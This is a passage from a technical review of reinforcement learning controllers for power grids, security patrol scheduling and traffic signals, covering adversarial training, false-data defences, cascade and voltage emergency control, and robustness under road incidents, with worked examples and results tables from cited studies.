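Attacks also changed which controller performed better. Without attacks, the KAIST controller lasted 790 steps and the Nanyang controller lasted 451. Against the adversary trained on the KAIST controller, the Nanyang controller lasted 98 steps and the KAIST controller lasted 18. That comparison favours the Nanyang controller because the adversary was trained on its rival, but the Nanyang controller also scored higher than the KAIST controller against an adversary trained on a third controller. It may be harder to mislead because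 it chooses between actions proposed by two policies.

### Training against the adversary

Pan and colleagues then used the adversary to improve the KAIST controller. They trained the controller normally for 100 rounds and under attack for another 100, then compared versions that had faced different opponents:

| Opponent in training | Steps without attacks | Steps under random attacks | Steps under the learned adversary |
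|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 46 |
| Random attacks | 746 | 102 | 24 |
| Learned adversary | 864 | 308 | 333 |

Only the version trained against the learned adversary completed every undisturbed episode. Training against random attacks made much less difference, so the gain probably came from the choice of attacks and not just from the extra training. But the improved controller's 333 steps cover only about 28 of the 72 hours, so the grid still tended to black out on the second day.

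The test had only ten scenarios, and the adversary had stopped learning before the controller began to train against it. Pan and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the improved controller, though one might have found a different weakness. They also barred the adversary from attacking lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout, so the results leave out the most damaging attacks.

Later results are less encouraging. In the experiments by van der Sar and colleagues, described earlier, controllers struggled under attack even after training for it. Pan and colleagues may have had better results because they started with a controller that could already run the grid, having found it difficult to train one from scratch under attack. Van der Sar and colleagues see promise in making training harder in stages, but warn that the stages need careful design.

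*Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) reports that training with an opponent gave lower rewards but much less variation between runs, which it interprets as a sign of more robust policies. However, five training runs can agree closely because they all reached the same mediocre result, so low variation is weak evidence of how the controllers would handle a new kind of attack.

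### Corrupted measurements

An attacker can also change the measurements that the controller receives, without attacking the lines. The controller then chooses an action that suits the false measurements rather than the actual state of the grid.

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested a published controller on a 14-substation grid with three sources of error. The first produced random faults, such as a missing reading, that lasted half an hour on average. The second made small changes to all the readings at every step, calculated to make the controller's preferred action look worse. The third was an RL policy that learned when and how to interfere.

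| Source of errors | Decisions changed per 1,000 steps | Reward and survival, compared with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% chance of a new fault per step | 6 | Above 90% |
| Random, a new fault at every step | 34 | Not consistently above 90% |
| Small calculated changes at every step | 2 | Above 90% |
| Learned interference | 53 | Below 30% |

The learned interference changed only about 60% more decisions than the heaviest random faults but did far more damage, so it mattered which decisions changed and when. Part of the difference may come from the size of the errors, because the learned policy could replace a few readings with extreme values, whereas the small calculated changes had to stay within a limit. A simple check for implausible readings might therefore prevent some of the damage, but Tjhay and colleagues did not test one.

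With the random faults, the controller took many more actions to earn about the same reward. Survival rates do not measure these extra actions, but on a real grid each needless switching action causes wear and some risk.

Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, tried to remove this weakness through training. Their controller adjusts solar inverters, batteries and other equipment once an hour to keep voltages within 5% of normal on a local network with 123 nodes. The simulated attacker knows the controller's neural network and alters the voltage readings to steer the controller towards its worst action. The basic attack calculates the changes once, and a stronger version refines them repeatedly.

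Over 50 simulated days, the ordinary controller had 650 voltage violations without attacks. The totals under attack were:

| Controller's training | Basic attack | Refined attack |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Basic attack | 0 | 257 |
| Refined attack | 0 | 0 |

Training on the refined attack protected the controller against both versions, but training on the basic attack left it partly exposed to the refined one. As in Pan's study, the controllers trained under attack also did slightly better when there were no attacks. Chung and Zhang likewise let the controller learn normal operation for the first 1,000 of the 9,000 training episodes before introducing attacks.

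The zeros are less conclusive than they look. Both attacks target one decision at a time and do not plan when to strike, whereas the most damaging interference in the test by Tjhay and colleagues used learned timing. The ordinary controller was also a weak baseline, since it broke the voltage limits about once every two hours even without an attack.

### Patrols as a game

A security patrol, like a grid controller, faces an opponent who responds to the defence. Researchers often model this as a Stackelberg security game, in which the defender first commits to a randomised schedule. The attacker watches long enough to learn how likely the patrol is to be at each target, but not where it will be on a given day, and then picks one to attack.

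Suppose one patrol protects two sites and stops any attack on the site where it is. A successful attack costs 10 at site A and 5 at site B. If the patrol is at A with probability p and at B the rest of the time, the expected losses are:

loss from an attack on A = 10 × (1 − p)

loss from an attack on B = 5 × p

The attacker chooses whichever loss is larger:

| Time at A | Loss if A is the target | Loss if B is the target | Attacker's choice |
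|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 | A |
| 67% | 3.33 | 3.33 | Either |
| 80% | 2 | 4 | B |
| 100% | 0 | 5 | B |

The best schedule makes the two expected losses equal, because any other schedule leaves the attacker a target with a higher expected loss. Solving 10 − 10p = 5p gives p = 2/3 and an expected loss of 3.33.

This also shows why past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. When the patrol is split equally between A and B, every attack is on A. If a planner concludes from the records that B is safe and moves the patrol to A permanently, the attacks will move to B and the expected loss will stay at 5.

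The patrol has to choose its site at random. A fixed rota of two days at A and one at B has the right proportions, but an attacker who knows the rota can strike whichever site is unguarded.

Committing to known odds does not disadvantage the defender in this example, where one side's loss is the other's gain. It can even help when the two sides value outcomes differently. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which committing first raises the defender's payoff from 2 to 3.5 by changing which target the attacker prefers.

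### Schedulers at an airport and in ports

Pita and colleagues built a scheduler called ARMOR for the police at Los Angeles airport. The police used it from August 2007 to place vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and from November 2007 to assign dog units to terminals as well. They had previously alternated their checkpoints in a pattern that an observer could learn to predict.

ARMOR models several kinds of attacker with different aims, each with an estimated probability. For the dog units, it took less than 80 seconds to solve a game with 784 possible assignments, eight options for the attacker and four kinds of attacker. Officers can override the schedule, for example after a tip-off, but frequent overrides change the schedule's probabilities, so it may no longer be the best one.

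In the model, three dog units on ARMOR's schedule scored higher than six that chose terminals with equal probability (1.37 against −1.47 on one day). ARMOR optimises this score, so the comparison shows the value of weighting the terminals only if the model is right. Police made several arrests at the scheduled checkpoints, typically over weapons in cars, but Pita and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment.

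The US Coast Guard has used a related scheduler in the port of Boston since April 2011. An, Shieh and colleagues (2012), in *PROTECT*, explain that it allows for attackers who make mistakes:

chance of attacking a target ∝ e^(λ × attacker's expected gain)

An attacker with λ = 0 picks a target at random, while one with a very large λ always picks the best target. In the two-site example with the patrol at A 80% of the time, the attacker's expected gains are 2 at A and 4 at B, so an attacker with λ = 1 picks B about 88% of the time. For Boston, An and colleagues chose λ = 1.5 after testing a range that Coast Guard experts considered plausible.

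Allowing for an imperfectly rational attacker also made the schedule less sensitive to the defender's errors in carrying it out. A schedule designed for a perfectly rational attacker tends to leave several targets tied as the most attractive, so a missed patrol at any of them gives the attacker a better option. In the two-site example, if other duties cut the time at A from 67% to 57%, the loss from an attack there rises from 3.33 to 4.33. In simulations where crews did not fully carry out their schedules, for every value of λ tested, PROTECT's method beat the one that assumes perfect rationality.

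The Coast Guard also compared real patrols before and after the change. Before, patrols peaked on one day of the week and were scarce on another, and the most valuable areas were not covered consistently. Afterwards, both problems largely disappeared. A team acting as attackers judged that the patrols had become a better deterrent, and crews reported more illegal activity without any extra boats. But the crews had also received better patrol guidance at the same time, so the schedule may not account for all of the improvement.

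### Can a patrol learn instead?

ARMOR and PROTECT do not use learning. Analysts supply the value of each target, and each program computes the best schedule against an attacker who responds to it. Klima and colleagues note that most research on security games takes this approach, with exceptions such as the RL studies of patrolling and poaching mentioned in the first section. Learning is attractive when nobody can write down the whole game in advance, but it has two difficulties here.

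Q-learning normally produces a policy that always takes the action with the highest value. In the two-site example, such a policy sends the patrol to the same site every day and loses at least 5 per attack, compared with 3.33 for the random schedule. The κ-operator shares the Stackelberg assumption that the attacker knows the defender's policy, but it does not solve this problem. It changes only how the controller values the next state, and the controller still takes the action with the highest value. A patrol needs a method that can learn action probabilities, such as policy gradient, or calculate them, such as minimax-Q.

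The other difficulty is getting enough experience to learn from. Poachers may strike often enough to provide some data, but a system guarding a port cannot learn by trial and error from terrorist attacks. It would have to train against a simulated attacker, and its designer would need to make much the same assumptions about targets and motives as someone computing a schedule.

### Learned defence of measurements

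Learned defences have more published results in the protection of grid measurements, where attacks are easy to simulate. In *A cascading policy learning framework for enhancing power grid resilience*, Chen, Nguyen and Hassanaly (2024) trained an attacker and a defender against each other. The defender detected previously unseen false data with 98.7% accuracy in under 200 milliseconds. A persistent attacker could still succeed. If each attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of going unnoticed, there would be a 73% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded.

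*ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) uses randomness instead, much as a patrol does. False data can pass a control centre's checks if the attacker knows which reading comes from which sensor and keeps the readings consistent. ROAM regularly shuffles the sensors' labels, so most of the false data ends up on the wrong sensors and looks inconsistent. The RL policy decides how many labels to shuffle, which ones, and how the control centre should restore them. A random-number generator seeds the shuffle, so the defence can stay unpredictable even if the policy always makes the same choice.

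The control centre can restore the labels quickly with a shared secret, or about 60 times more slowly with a model that predicts what each sensor should read. The faster method is risky because an attacker might obtain the secret. In one test, about 31% of attacks succeeded undetected without shuffling. Shuffling a fifth of the sensors cut this to 13% when the attacker lacked the secret, but raised it to 46% when the attacker had it.

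Haider and colleagues tested the learned policy on new attacks of the kind used in training, and then against an RL attacker that could observe and respond to the defence:

| Grid | Undetected attacks: ordinary | Undetected attacks: adaptive | Error in targeted readings: ordinary | Error in targeted readings: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nodes | 2.2% | 2.6% | 15% | 38% |
| 57 nodes | 2.9% | 1.8% | 32% | 58% |
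| 118 nodes | 1.7% | 1.1% | 5% | 21% |

On the two larger grids, the adaptive attacker had fewer undetected successes but caused much larger errors. The share of undetected attacks therefore makes the defence look stronger than it was. A controller that relies on these readings would have a less accurate picture of the grid, even though the control centre had detected most of the attacks.

It is also unclear how much the learning contributed. On the 14-node grid, a fixed rule that shuffled every sensor allowed 1.3% of attacks to succeed undetected, with an error of 16%. The learned policy allowed 2.2%, with an error of 15%, although these results came from a separate test. Its advantage may be that it shuffled only three-quarters of the sensors, rather than that it gave better protection.

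The researchers then tested the policy, without retraining it, in real time with one physical sensor and 18 virtual ones. The policy neutralised 290 of 342 attacked sets of readings (85%), and the detection rate reached 83% by the end of the session, compared with 93% in simulation. The test used an attack on several sensors at once but did not include the adaptive attacker.

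## Emergency control once a disturbance is under way

After a fault or an attack, a controller's options depend on how fast the disturbance spreads. Frequency and voltage can collapse within seconds, while an overloaded line may take many minutes to overheat.

| Time available | What is going wrong | Actions that can still help |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to seconds | Frequency moves away from normal, or generators fall out of step | Changing the output of batteries and solar inverters, switching on braking resistors, automatic load shedding |
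| Up to several seconds | Voltage stays low after a short circuit | Automatic load shedding at particular substations |
| Minutes | Lines carry more than their limits | Redispatch, topology actions, load shedding by operators |

Human operators need minutes to respond to a disturbance, and sometimes even that is too slow. The 2011 blackout in the south-western United States unfolded over 11 minutes, which did not give operators enough time to understand the causes and respond, according to *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Huang et al., 2019). Automatic emergency controls are fast enough, but they mostly use fixed settings that engineers worked out in advance from a few typical scenarios. RL might produce a controller that adapts to the actual state of the grid.

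### Cascades that come in stages

An earthquake may bring down one power line and an aftershock another. In *Mitigating Multi-Stage Cascading Failure by Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu and Liu (2019) treat each such disturbance and the line trips that follow it as one stage, which is one step for the controller.

In the earlier example, three lines, each with a limit of 140 MW, together carry 300 MW to a city. If a storm brings one down and the controller does nothing, the other two overload and trip, and the city loses its whole supply. Shedding 20 MW of load immediately keeps both remaining lines within their limits and maintains the other 280 MW of supply.

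The storm may then bring down a second line. Suppose the controller can shed at most 100 MW per stage. If it shed 20 MW at first, a further cut of 100 MW would leave 180 MW on the last line, which would trip. If it shed 60 MW at first, the same cut would leave 140 MW, and the line would hold.

| First cut | Total loss if the second line survives | Total loss if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 MW | 300 MW |
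| 20 MW | 20 MW | 300 MW |
| 60 MW | 60 MW | 160 MW |

If the second line fails with probability p, the expected loss is 20 + 280p after the small cut and 60 + 100p after the larger one. The larger cut is better if p is above about 22%. A controller that handled each stage separately would always choose the small cut.

In Zhu and Liu's controller, an RL policy sets line limits, and a conventional optimiser handles redispatch and load shedding within those limits. Low limits leave more slack for the next stage, but the optimiser may find no solution that satisfies them. On a 118-substation grid, the controller avoided collapse in 75–77% of its 400 training episodes. *Power Grid Cascading Failure Mitigation by Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, 2021) reported 78% over 10,000 episodes. Neither study compared the controller with one that used no learning.

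Meng, Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation*, made that comparison. Their controller has four main parts:

- **State:** the loading of each line, and the power, voltage and phase angle at each node.
- **Action:** the output of every generator, as a fraction of its capacity.
- **Reward:** a bonus for winning, which shrinks as more load is lost, and a smaller bonus if at least half of the remaining islands reach a steady state. Generation costs and lost load reduce the reward.
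- **Stopping rule:** an episode has at most three stages and ends in a win or a loss.

They trained the controller for 300 episodes on each grid, then tested it on another 1,000:

| Controller | Wins on 14 substations | Wins on 118 substations |
|---|---|---|
| RL | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| All generators at half capacity | 85.6% | 97.0% |
| All generators at full capacity | 93.3% | 8.4% |
| Random output | 52.0% | 51.7% |

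On the larger grid, a fixed one-line rule performed within a percentage point of the learned policy. The policy had 22 losses in 1,000 episodes and the rule had 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that most of the policy's actions were similar because the states it encountered differed so little. RL still has some advantage, since neither fixed rule did well on both grids.

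The win rate does not show how much load the controller saved, because the reward formula can count a win even when some islands have blacked out. Meng and colleagues give no separate figure for lost load and do not say whether the test cascades differed from those in training.

### Disconnecting a line to stop a cascade

Losing a line can reduce the flow on another, so a controller can sometimes stop a cascade by deliberately disconnecting a line. Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) trained a controller to do this in *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph*. An influence graph records how strongly the failure of one component affects the chance that others fail next. Standard versions use only the most recent group of outages. Zhou and colleagues included all earlier outages and the current loading of every line, and let the controller choose an action after each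 group. Judging by historical records, these groups typically come 10 to 20 minutes apart, which leaves time to act.

The controller can disconnect one line or do nothing, and the episode ends when no new lines fail. In the simulation, a line never trips from overload below its limit and always trips at 150% of it. In between, the probability rises in proportion to the overload, so a line at 110% has a 20% chance of tripping. The controller was trained to favour doing nothing before RL began, so it then had to learn when to intervene.

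Compared with taking no action, the controller clearly reduced the number of further outages but reduced load shedding only slightly. The tests covered 1,000 random cascades on each of two grids, with 14 and 118 substations. Cascades on the larger grid started with two to four failed lines, often lines that met at the same point.

The reason is the reward, which subtracts about 1 point for each new line outage but only the share of load lost for load shedding. Cutting off half of all customers therefore subtracts 0.5, half the penalty for losing one line. The penalty is 100 if the power-flow calculation fails, but small for a blackout that the simulator can calculate. The study also describes no separate test conditions. Training and testing both used random outages and a week of demand and generation data.

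Dwivedi, Tajer and colleagues (2024), in *RL for Mitigating Cascading Failures*, addressed an earlier problem, which is that random line switching during training soon causes a blackout. The controller then gets little experience of anything later in the episode. Their method uses the line-outage formula to guide exploration:

1. Find the line closest to its limit.
2. List the lines whose removal would bring it within its limit without overloading any other line.
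3. Add any disconnected lines that are ready to go back into service.
4. Try the action with the highest estimated reward.

The test scenarios were separate from the 450 used for training and tuning, and each lasted 28 days, or 8,062 steps. There were 32 for the 36-substation grid and 34 for the 118-substation grid. The average numbers of steps survived, with no charge for switching, were:

| Controller | 36 substations | 118 substations |
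|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 4,734 | 4,372 |
| Only reconnecting lines | 4,744 | 2,814 |
| Conventional optimisation of line switching | 4,063 | 4,004 |
| RL with random exploration | 5,929 | 4,813 |
| RL with guided exploration | 6,657 | 5,767 |

Both RL versions trained for the same length of time on each grid, so the gain from guidance is fairly convincing. The gain grew when the researchers penalized each switching action. With the highest penalty on the smaller grid, random exploration led to 4,916 steps and guided exploration to 6,761.

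Dwivedi and colleagues split their scenarios at random, and their test set included every month of the year. Their results show that the controller can handle new days of a familiar kind, but not whether it can handle a new kind of emergency. The researchers also measured survival time rather than load saved. None of these three studies therefore establishes how much load learned cascade control would save.

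### Load shedding when voltage fails to recover

A short circuit lowers the voltage nearby. Protection equipment usually clears the short circuit within a fraction of a second, but by then air-conditioner motors may have stalled. Stalled motors draw heavy current, which can hold the voltage down for several more seconds. This delayed recovery can lead to outages over a wide area, according to *Scalable Voltage Control using Structure-Driven Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

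The planning standard that Huang and colleagues used requires voltage to return to 80% of normal within 0.33 seconds, 90% within 0.5 seconds and 95% within 1.5 seconds. Utilities usually rely on relays that shed load in steps if the local voltage stays too low. These relays do not coordinate with one another, so they can disconnect more customers than necessary.

Huang and colleagues trained a single controller for three substations on a 39-node grid. Every tenth of a second, it could cut 20% of the original load at any of them. The reward fell with low voltage and with the amount of load shed, and there was a penalty of 1,000 if any voltage was still below 95% four seconds after the fault cleared.

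Training used faults at three places. The 960 test scenarios covered 30 places, four fault durations, four levels of demand and two versions of the air-conditioner model. Load shedding was necessary in 462 of them. The researchers compared the controller with relays and with model predictive control, which repeatedly uses a model of the grid to calculate the best sequence of actions:

| RL compared with | Scenarios | Share in which RL scored higher |
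|---|---|---|
| Relays | 462 | 92% |
| Model predictive control, correct motor model | 229 | 57% |
| Model predictive control, motor settings wrong by 10% | 233 | 91% |

The two central controllers, RL and predictive control, performed almost equally well when the model was correct, but RL had a large advantage when the motors behaved differently from the model. RL averaged 0.13 seconds of computing time, against 23.73 seconds for predictive control, in an event that lasted eight seconds. In one example with heavy demand, RL shed about 135 MW less load than the relays and about 41 MW less than predictive control.

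The scores come from the same reward that the RL controller learned to maximise, which favours it over the relays. The 92% win rate also leaves about 36 scenarios in which the relays did at least as well. These cases matter most for rare events, but the win rate does not measure how serious the failures were.

Huang and colleagues also trained a controller for a braking resistor, which absorbs power to stop generators from speeding up and falling out of step. Without it, their four-generator grid could withstand a short circuit of at most 0.583 seconds. The learned controller kept the grid stable in all 220 test scenarios, which had faults lasting up to 0.7 seconds.

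Later work added other tools or moved to larger grids. Zhang, Yue and Wang (2021), in *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined RL with an expert system and found that the combination acted sooner and more effectively than a standard relay. *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extended load shedding to 34 places on a 300-node grid and aimed to shorten training by learning a model of the grid. Its policy also received the fault's location, start time and duration, which a real control system would have to work out within moments. An unusual fault may be hard to classify.

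Some voltage problems develop slowly enough to allow less drastic remedies than disconnecting customers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Voltage Stability Control* (2022) studies one such remedy, paying customers to reduce demand. The controller has to account for uncertainty about how much reduction will be available and at what price.

### Penalties that rise near a limit

In Huang's reward, the voltage penalty starts only after the voltage falls below the requirement. A barrier function gives an earlier warning because it grows without bound as the system approaches a limit. A simple one is:

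penalty = 1 / (voltage − required voltage)

With a requirement of 0.90, the penalty rises from 20 at a voltage of 0.95 to 100 at 0.91 and 1,000 at 0.901, so the controller has a reason to act before the voltage falls below the required level. Just after a fault, the voltage may be far below its normal range, so the required voltage has to start low and rise over time.

*Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems* (2021) applies this idea to load shedding. A barrier function in the reward only gives the policy an incentive during training to stay within the limit, so the policy may still break the limit after a fault unlike those it trained on. Guaranteeing that it won't requires a separate proof or a safety filter.

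### Networks with a built-in stability proof

A Lyapunov function measures how far a system is from its safe operating point. It is zero at that point and positive everywhere else nearby. If it keeps falling until it reaches zero, the system must return to safe operation.

Take one generator with frequency deviation ω, inertia M and natural damping D. An inverter, the device that connects a battery or solar plant to the grid, draws extra power u(ω) when the frequency is high and supplies extra power when it is low. The deviation changes as follows:

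M × rate of change of ω = −Dω − u(ω)

A suitable Lyapunov function is V = ½Mω², the energy in the deviation. It changes at the rate:

rate of change of V = −Dω² − ω × u(ω)

The first term is never positive, and neither is the second as long as u always has the same sign as ω. With D = 1 and ω = 0.1, a response of 0.3 makes V fall at a rate of 0.04. If a badly trained network outputs −0.3 instead, V rises at a rate of 0.02 and the deviation grows.

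Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, extended this proof to a whole grid. Their Lyapunov function also includes the energy associated with phase angles between nodes. After a lasting loss of generation, the grid may settle slightly away from its normal frequency, so the response must increase steadily with the deviation as well as have the right sign.

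They built this rule into the neural network. For positive deviations, the response is a chain of straight segments that starts at zero, and training can adjust the slopes but cannot make them negative. Suppose the slopes are 2 up to a deviation of 0.05, 0.5 from there to 0.10, and 3 beyond. At a deviation of 0.12, the response is 2 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.02 = 0.185. A mirror-image design handles negative deviations, and a cap keeps the response within the inverter's power limits.

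The proof is useful for rare events because it does not depend on which disturbances occurred in training. It also holds for different grid layouts, so losing a line does not automatically invalidate it. Each inverter needs only its own frequency reading, so the control does not rely on communications in an emergency.

The proof does have important assumptions:

- Lines lose no energy, and voltages stay fixed.
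- The phase angles of connected nodes differ by less than 90 degrees.
- The grid still has a workable operating point after the disturbance.

The analysis assumes fixed voltages, so it does not cover the kind of collapse that occurred in Spain in 2025. A severe fault could also push the angles outside the permitted range.

Cui and colleagues tested the controller on a 39-node grid, using a more detailed generator model than the one in the proof. An ordinary neural network seemed to train successfully but caused large, unstable oscillations in operation. The constrained network was stable, and it scored about 11% lower than the best conventional linear controller on a combined measure of frequency deviations and control effort, where lower is better. But these tests used initial frequency deviations of at most 0.15 Hz and a small jump in demand, not a major short circuit or the loss of a large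 power station.

No general formula for a Lyapunov function exists for grids whose lines lose energy, as real lines do. *Lyapunov-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Power System Transient Stability* (2021) therefore trains a second neural network to act as one, and penalises the controller when the learned function does not decrease. This cut the control cost by about 19% compared with linear control, against 14% without the penalty, and some controllers trained without it failed to stabilise the grid. However, the penalty applies only to states reached in training, and the paper leaves open how large a disturbance the controller can survive.

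More recent work tests larger disturbances without providing this kind of proof. In *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026), a single controller keeps the grid N-1 secure while improving its damping, which is how quickly oscillations die away. The tests used demand patterns that were not in the training data. In a further case study, better damping made the grid more stable after both small and large disturbances. However, damping describes small oscillations around one operating point, so good damping cannot guarantee recovery from every large fault.

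### What the simulations leave out

The cascade studies mostly calculate one steady state after another and skip the seconds in between. Meng's simulator, for example, determines whether an island survives by comparing its generation with its demand. A real island with enough generating capacity can still black out if its frequency falls before the generators respond.

Protection devices are also missing or heavily simplified. In Zhou's model, a line below its limit cannot trip during the cascade. But in 2003, three lines tripped while within their ratings, and protective relays then spread the blackout. A controller trained without such relays could choose an action that looks harmless in the simulator but trips a relay on the real grid. The 10-to-20-minute gap between outages is also only typical, and the final phases of the 2003 and 2025 blackouts were much faster.

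Replacing these models with more detailed ones would slow training, which already requires many thousands of simulations. This is one reason none of these test grids has more than 300 nodes, whereas real transmission grids can have thousands. Zhou and colleagues suggest calibrating the simulator with historical outages and running a quick, detailed check before any action. The check would help with overloads that develop over minutes, but there may be no time for it when voltage is collapsing.

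### The cost of a false alarm

Shedding load harms customers even when the alarm is false. In the three-line example, cutting 20 MW prevents a loss of 300 MW, so it is worthwhile on average if at least one alarm in 15 is real. A controller that maximises expected reward would therefore make up to 14 needless cuts for each blackout it prevented, which operators and the public might not accept. A higher penalty for shedding would reduce needless cuts, but the controller would miss more real emergencies.

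The published tests provide little evidence on this trade-off. Huang's reward includes a small penalty for shedding load during normal operation, but the reported comparisons cover only the 462 scenarios that required shedding, so they do not show how often the controller disconnected customers in the other 498. An attacker who could falsify the voltage readings might also trigger load shedding.

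Disconnecting load unnecessarily can endanger the grid as well as inconvenience customers. It leaves the lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise voltage. When voltage is already too high, as it was in Spain on 28 April 2025, a further rise could cause more generators to disconnect.

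## Road, rail and air traffic

A traffic jam usually takes minutes to spread, whereas voltage or frequency on a power grid can collapse within seconds. Cars and trains can also wait, unlike electricity. A road or rail controller therefore has more chances to correct a mistake, but a learned controller can still turn a local blockage into a much larger one.

### How a learned traffic signal works

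A phase is a set of movements through a junction that get a green light together. Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, built an RL controller that chooses a phase every ten seconds. It observes the longest queue in each phase and the time since that phase last had a green light. The reward depends on how the squares of those queue lengths change, which gives long queues heavy weight.

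Suppose 20 cars are waiting on a main road and 12 on a side road, and ten seconds of green normally clears five cars from either. Ignoring new arrivals, a green light for the main road reduces the sum of the squared queue lengths by 20² − 15² = 175, while one for the side road reduces it by 12² − 7² = 95. The controller therefore chooses the main road.

Now suppose a crash beyond the junction lets only one car from the main road through. Serving the main road then reduces the sum by only 20² − 19² = 39, so the side road is the better choice. But a policy trained on normal traffic still estimates the reduction at 175, because its inputs are the same as on a busy day. It therefore keeps giving the main road a green light. As more cars arrive, the main queue grows, which raises the policy's estimate further, and the side road backs up as well.

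Four kinds of controller that don't learn serve as baselines:

- **Fixed-time control** follows a set timetable and ignores the queues.
- **Actuated control** lengthens or shortens each green light as sensors detect vehicles.
- **Greedy control** serves the phase with the most approaching vehicles.
- **Max-pressure control** subtracts the queue on the road ahead from the queue waiting to enter it, and serves the phase with the largest difference.

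Max-pressure control stops favouring the main road once a queue builds up beyond the junction, provided that the sensors reach that queue.

### Practising for one blockage

Rodrigues and Azevedo tested their controller on one simulated junction with four approaches, using traffic counts from a real one. The average delays in seconds were:

| Conditions | Fixed-time | Actuated | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
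| Normal morning | 274 | 234 | 135 |
| Twice the traffic heading to an event | 313 | 237 | 171 |
| 2.5 times the traffic leaving an event | 347 | 253 | 239 |
| Some lanes of one approach blocked for two hours | 335 | 257 | 191 |

When the RL controller had trained on the conditions it was tested in, its delay was 42% below that of actuated control on a normal morning, but only 5% below it when crowds were leaving an event. When a controller trained on normal traffic was tested with blocked lanes, travel times almost tripled in the most extreme cases.

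The actuated controller used the simulator's default settings, so it was fairly easy to beat. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) compared RL with an optimised actuated controller, also at a single junction, and RL still reduced delay by 11–31%, depending on the traffic movement. A version trained on several demand patterns kept its advantage under very different patterns that were not used in training.

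### Incidents across a network

A blockage affects more than one junction, because queues spread upstream and drivers change route. In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) simulated both effects on five networks. Each simulated hour had two incidents at random places and times. Drivers learned of them from sources such as radio, road signs and the slow traffic itself, and some took another route.

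Two of the four RL methods illustrate the range of designs. In IDQN, each junction learns its own Q-values and does not communicate with the others. In FMA2C, regional managers set goals for the junctions. These are the average delays in seconds, first without incidents and then with them:

| Controller | Regular grid, 16 junctions | Cologne, 3 junctions | Ingolstadt, 21 junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
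| Fixed-time | 93 → 103 | 39 → 80 | 150 → 163 |
| Greedy | 35 → 49 | 101 → 139 | 160 → 192 |
| Max-pressure | 49 → 70 | 95 → 166 | 421 → 424 |
| IDQN | 34 → 81 | 62 → 133 | 107 → 128 |
| FMA2C | 105 → 123 | 54 → 102 | 117 → 148 |

On the regular grid, IDQN matched the greedy rule when there were no incidents but had much longer delays when there were. In Ingolstadt, IDQN was the best of the five methods with or without incidents, while in Cologne the fixed timetable performed best. The RL figures somewhat overstate performance because they come from each method's best period of training.

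When Nguyen and colleagues tested trained policies under incidents, those trained on normal traffic often did better than those trained with incidents. They suggest that the second group had adapted too closely to the particular incidents in its training. This conflicts with Rodrigues and Azevedo's 2019 results less than it seems to, because that study blocked the same approach road in training and testing. Nguyen and colleagues varied the place, time and severity of the incidents and did not tell the controllers where they were.

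### When a road closes completely

The same group later tested a more severe case. *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) compared five RL controllers with a planner that learns a model of traffic but does not use RL. Its neural network predicts how queues will respond to different sequences of signal phases. The planner searches for a sequence that keeps queues short over the next 20 to 60 seconds, applies the first phase and plans again ten seconds later.

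On a regular grid, they used five scenarios with two random incidents each. The worst included a full closure that lasted until the end of the run. The average travel times in seconds were:

| Controller | Milder scenario | Full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 292 | 349 |
| Max-pressure | 162 | 282 |
| IDQN | 152 | 572 |
| MPLight (RL that uses pressure as an input) | 161 | 233 |
| Planner with learned traffic model | 139 | 208 |

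IDQN was faster than max-pressure in three of the five scenarios but took twice as long in the worst one. Testing only those three scenarios would have favored IDQN, the wrong controller for an emergency. MPLight performed much better, so not all RL controllers fail this way.

Each RL method had one version trained with incidents and one trained without, and the comparison used the better one. For four of the five methods, this was the version trained without incidents on the regular grid but the version trained with them in the Ingolstadt network. Whether training with incidents helps may therefore depend on the road layout as well as on the incidents.

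In Ingolstadt, average travel time was 233 seconds with the planner, 310 with max-pressure, 333 with fixed-time and between 308 and 477 with the RL controllers. The planner did better partly because it could also count cars waiting beyond the range of the standard sensors. Many approaches there widen into short turning lanes, and the standard sensors cover only those lanes, so a controller can keep its measured queues short while a longer queue builds up behind those lanes.

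Giving max-pressure the same count cut its travel time to 268 seconds, which closed just over half of the gap with the planner and beat all the RL controllers. Without the count, the planner did no better than ordinary max-pressure. The RL controllers never had this information, so the test can't measure how well they would have used it. In a smaller set of runs, replacing the learned traffic model with a conventional one raised travel time by 31–34%.

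This study also counted the vehicles that never entered the network. Under ordinary max-pressure there were 193 out of 4,240, compared with 12 under the planner. Averaging over only the vehicles that entered would have made max-pressure look better because it kept others out. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this by including the time vehicles spent waiting to enter.

### Missing readings, late actions and false data

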